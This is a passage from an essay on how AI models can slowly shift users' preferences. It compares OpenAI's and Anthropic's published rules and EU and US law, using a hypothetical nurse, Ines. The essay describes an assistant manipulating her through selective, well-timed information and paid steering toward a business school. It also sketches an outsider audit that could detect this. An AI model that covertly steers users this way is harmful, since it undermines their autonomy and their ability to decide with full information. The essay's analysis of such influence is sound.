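To interrupt people at the right moment, an assistant has to recognise that moment. Xu and colleagues argue that software that waits for a complaint will never detect a harmful pattern as it builds up. They also insist that a system should not keep a lasting classification of its user as vulnerable. Such labels stigmatise people and give others an excuse to override them, and a person's vulnerability may pass within a few months.

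These two demands conflict. A system can't detect six months of drift if it deletes its assessments each evening, but keeping them creates a record of Ines's weaknesses, which is what a manipulator would want. One solution would be to record the assistant's conduct, such as how often it praised her or mentioned salaries, instead of her state of mind. The company could then find a lopsided pattern without assessing anyone psychologically.

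### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two of the largest developers publish long documents about how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, plays a similar part in training Claude but relies more on describing a good character than on rules.

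OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out deliberate steering. In February 2025, OpenAI told its models not to steer users with an agenda. That October, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the latest revision leaves such red lines unchanged. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason, and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people.

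Anthropic says Claude should not try to maximise engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good. In the passages of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI focuses on approval, writing that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. Seeking engagement isn't quite the same as seeking approval, since a chatbot could hold Ines's attention for months while telling her unwelcome things.

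Anthropic and OpenAI treat independent thinking more similarly. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone may want a model to write code for her without wanting to learn programming. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to information she has overlooked or to a chance to think again. For example, a model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as her decision.

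The email is an easy case because the sender will be calm tomorrow and will judge by much the same values as today. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers this obvious, so they give no guidance in hard cases. Ines's case is hard because by July she would, on reflection, endorse her reliance and her new career, so an assistant that consulted her reflective judgement would find nothing wrong.

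Another of Anthropic's tests is better. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to Christman's question of whether a person would disown a desire if she knew its history, and Ines's approval isn't enough to pass it. An assistant that brought up salaries only when she was exhausted would plainly fail. But the test assumes that the system has some grasp of what it is doing, and an assistant that looks at one conversation at a time may not be aware of any influence to disclose.

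Under the new Model Spec, models should also use memories and earlier conversations to adapt to a user, without over-generalising or overriding the details of her request. By Mowshowitz's account, they should work this information in silently or naturally where possible. That makes conversation more pleasant, but it also hides the personalisation from the user. A button that showed which memories had shaped an answer would keep the conversation natural and let Ines check when she wanted to.

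#### Could an outsider check?

OpenAI and Anthropic each assess whether their own models behave as intended. OpenAI admits that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), which quotes the admission, concludes that people can find out how well the models comply only by using them. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the reports it publishes with new models.

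Outsiders can test some of it by replaying the whole six months. Grading single replies would not be enough, because Ines's assistant would pass. Testers could script several hundred imaginary nurses with the same complaints about the rota, make half of them sound exhausted, and count how often the assistant mentioned business salaries and other nursing jobs to each group. If the exhausted nurses heard more about salaries and less about nursing jobs than the others did, the testers would have good reason to suspect a breach of both companies' documents, whether or not any real nurse had changed her mind.

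Such an audit examines the software's behavior, but learning how it affects people requires following real users for months, and the companies hold nearly all the records. Sharma and colleagues showed that a company can examine its own product critically on a huge scale, though they did not follow individual users.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this into law. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That same month, the European Commission published guidelines explaining how it interprets each element of the article, though they don't bind the courts.

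The ban applies only if every element is present. The table shows how this rule applies to two versions of Ines's story. In one, a business school pays the developer to steer tired users towards its courses. In the other, nobody planned anything, and the software learned from users' ratings that they like talk of ambition.

| What Article 5(1)(a) requires | Paid steering | Unplanned drift |
|---|---|---|
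| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably | Disputed |
| Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Probably | Only as an effect, which needs evidence |
| The person takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | Hard to show for Ines | Hard to show for Ines |
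| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The second element covers more than subliminal techniques, which work below awareness, like the single frames of ice cream in Crisp's cinema. An assistant's articles and compliments are in plain view, but the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people are aware of and still cannot resist. Under the guidelines, the element can include a system that picks up manipulative techniques during training, for example by learning to exploit human feedback, even though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude drift that nobody intended. A developer could still argue that praising a nurse's talents is ordinary encouragement, since the guidelines leave room for lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects a person's autonomy.

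The words "or the effect" in the third element help Ines, because nobody has to prove what the developer wanted. Impairment is harder to prove, because she could read, compare salaries and ask about other jobs throughout. Her lawyer would have to argue that six months of selective information had left her less able to make an informed decision, even though no single evening had.

The law fits gradual influence worst in its fourth element, which concerns a decision. Ines made a decision when she applied for the degree, but Marta drifted from novels to histories without making one. Even in Ines's case, a randomised trial could not show that she applied because of the assistant.

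The ban's last requirement is significant harm. The Commission counts psychological and financial harm as well as physical injury, and the preamble mentions harm that builds up over time when a system exploits people's vulnerabilities. Ines's tuition fees and two years without a salary might be significant. If she likes her new career, though, it's hard to say what the harm is, unless it is the loss of authorship of the choice, which the Act does not clearly treat as a harm. The ban would not cover Marta's new taste in books, however she had acquired it.

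A neighbouring provision, Article 5(1)(b), bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it doesn't cover tiredness after a late shift.

So the ban could apply to a company that sold access to Ines on evenings when she was tired. It is much less likely to cover slow influence that leaves people content, and it was never meant to cover influence that does no other damage.

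### Rules for feeds and companions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. That version doesn't have to be the default, so Marta would have to choose it herself, and she may not because she likes her feed.

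Other parts of the Act depend less on the user. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks that their design and recommenders pose to, for example, public debate and mental well-being. Approved researchers can demand data to study those risks. These duties apply without proof that a particular user took a particular decision, so they suit slow effects much better than the AI Act's test does. In February 2026, the Commission used them to reach a preliminary finding against TikTok over features such as endless scrolling and its highly personalised recommender. The finding concerned compulsive use, not changes in what people value. The Act was also written for platforms and search engines, and many chatbots are not clearly either. A chatbot that looks things up on the web may qualify, but one that only talks to Ines about her day resembles neither.

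The Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. In its 2026 work programme, it scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies have no new duties under it yet.

Some US states have passed laws about companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires a disclosure wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. It also adds protections for children, including a reminder every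 three hours to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

These laws address emergencies and long sessions. Someone who chats for twenty minutes every evening for a year will never reach the three-hour reminder, and Ines knew all along that she was talking to software. An early version of the Californian bill came closer to addressing gradual influence, because it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbots more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

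#### A duty of loyalty

*The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) goes further, calling for laws that protect freedom of thought, prohibit cognitive manipulation and require AI agents to act in their users' best interests, as well as competition policy that makes such products profitable. Radsch writes that companies currently owe chatbot users "no duty of loyalty" and face no clear restrictions on interfering with their mental autonomy. The claim about restrictions is too sweeping for Europe, where Article 5 does restrict companies, but the claim about loyalty is closer to correct, because a duty of loyalty goes beyond a ban on harmful manipulation.

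A lawyer or trustee who owes a client loyalty may not secretly take money from the other side, even if the client ends up satisfied. Applied to assistants, the same rule would forbid the business school's payments. Nobody would have to measure Ines's preferences, establish what she would otherwise have done or wait for her to feel wronged, so the rule suits slow, welcome influence better than most remedies do. It would do less about drift that nobody paid for. A company could say it had served Ines loyally all along, and the dispute would then be over whether it owed that loyalty to her as the nurse she was in January or as the applicant she had become by July.

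### Who decides which preferences are authentic?

Laws and designs that protect people's "real" preferences require somebody to decide which preferences are real. A regulator who admires nursing and looks down on sales might conclude that software had led Ines astray, yet see nothing wrong with the sales manager whose assistant had turned him into a nurse. Ines is an adult and says she is happy. Telling her that her happiness doesn't count because a machine helped produce it would insult her and replace a company's influence with an official's. Governments also have their own reasons for wanting citizens to hold certain opinions.

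The companies recognise this danger in their own case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not want its models to act on a view of what is good for society. The revised Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". Xu and colleagues say that rules for vulnerable groups also risk paternalism, and that if a cautious rule drives lonely people away from a supervised chatbot, many will go to an unsupervised one.

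Most of the useful measures don't require anyone to judge a person's preferences. A ban on secret payments applies whichever career the payments promote. An assistant that lists nursing jobs alongside business courses leaves Ines free to pick either, and so does a log that she can read. As Graff argued with the example of asbestos, we can hold a company responsible for exposing people to a risk without deciding which of them it harmed. These measures deal with how companies try to influence people, and courts already judge methods of influence in cases of fraud or undue influence.

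Someone has to choose what the assistant recommends, how it uses Ines's memories and which ratings it learns from, so leaving people alone isn't possible. If lawmakers stay out of it, the company makes those choices. This weakens the claim that a rule would intrude on a choice that was previously hers alone, though it doesn't entitle the state to choose instead.

The reply doesn't remove the problem entirely, because deciding which alternatives an assistant must mention, or how much praise is too one-sided, still requires a view about what a reasonable person would want to know. The problem is harder with children. Xu and colleagues accept that a child's age is reason enough for extra protection, because the main risk is that thousands of ordinary conversations will teach her what to expect from a relationship before she can question it. Nobody can ask what she valued beforehand, so adults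 have to rely on their own ideas of a good upbringing, as they do when they choose her school.

For adults, lawmakers could require the protections to be on by default but let people turn them off. A man who wants an assistant to make him more ambitious could then ask for six months of encouragement without any reminders about other careers. This respects his wishes, but it also gives companies that profit from steering their users a reason to make the reminders as easy as possible to turn off.
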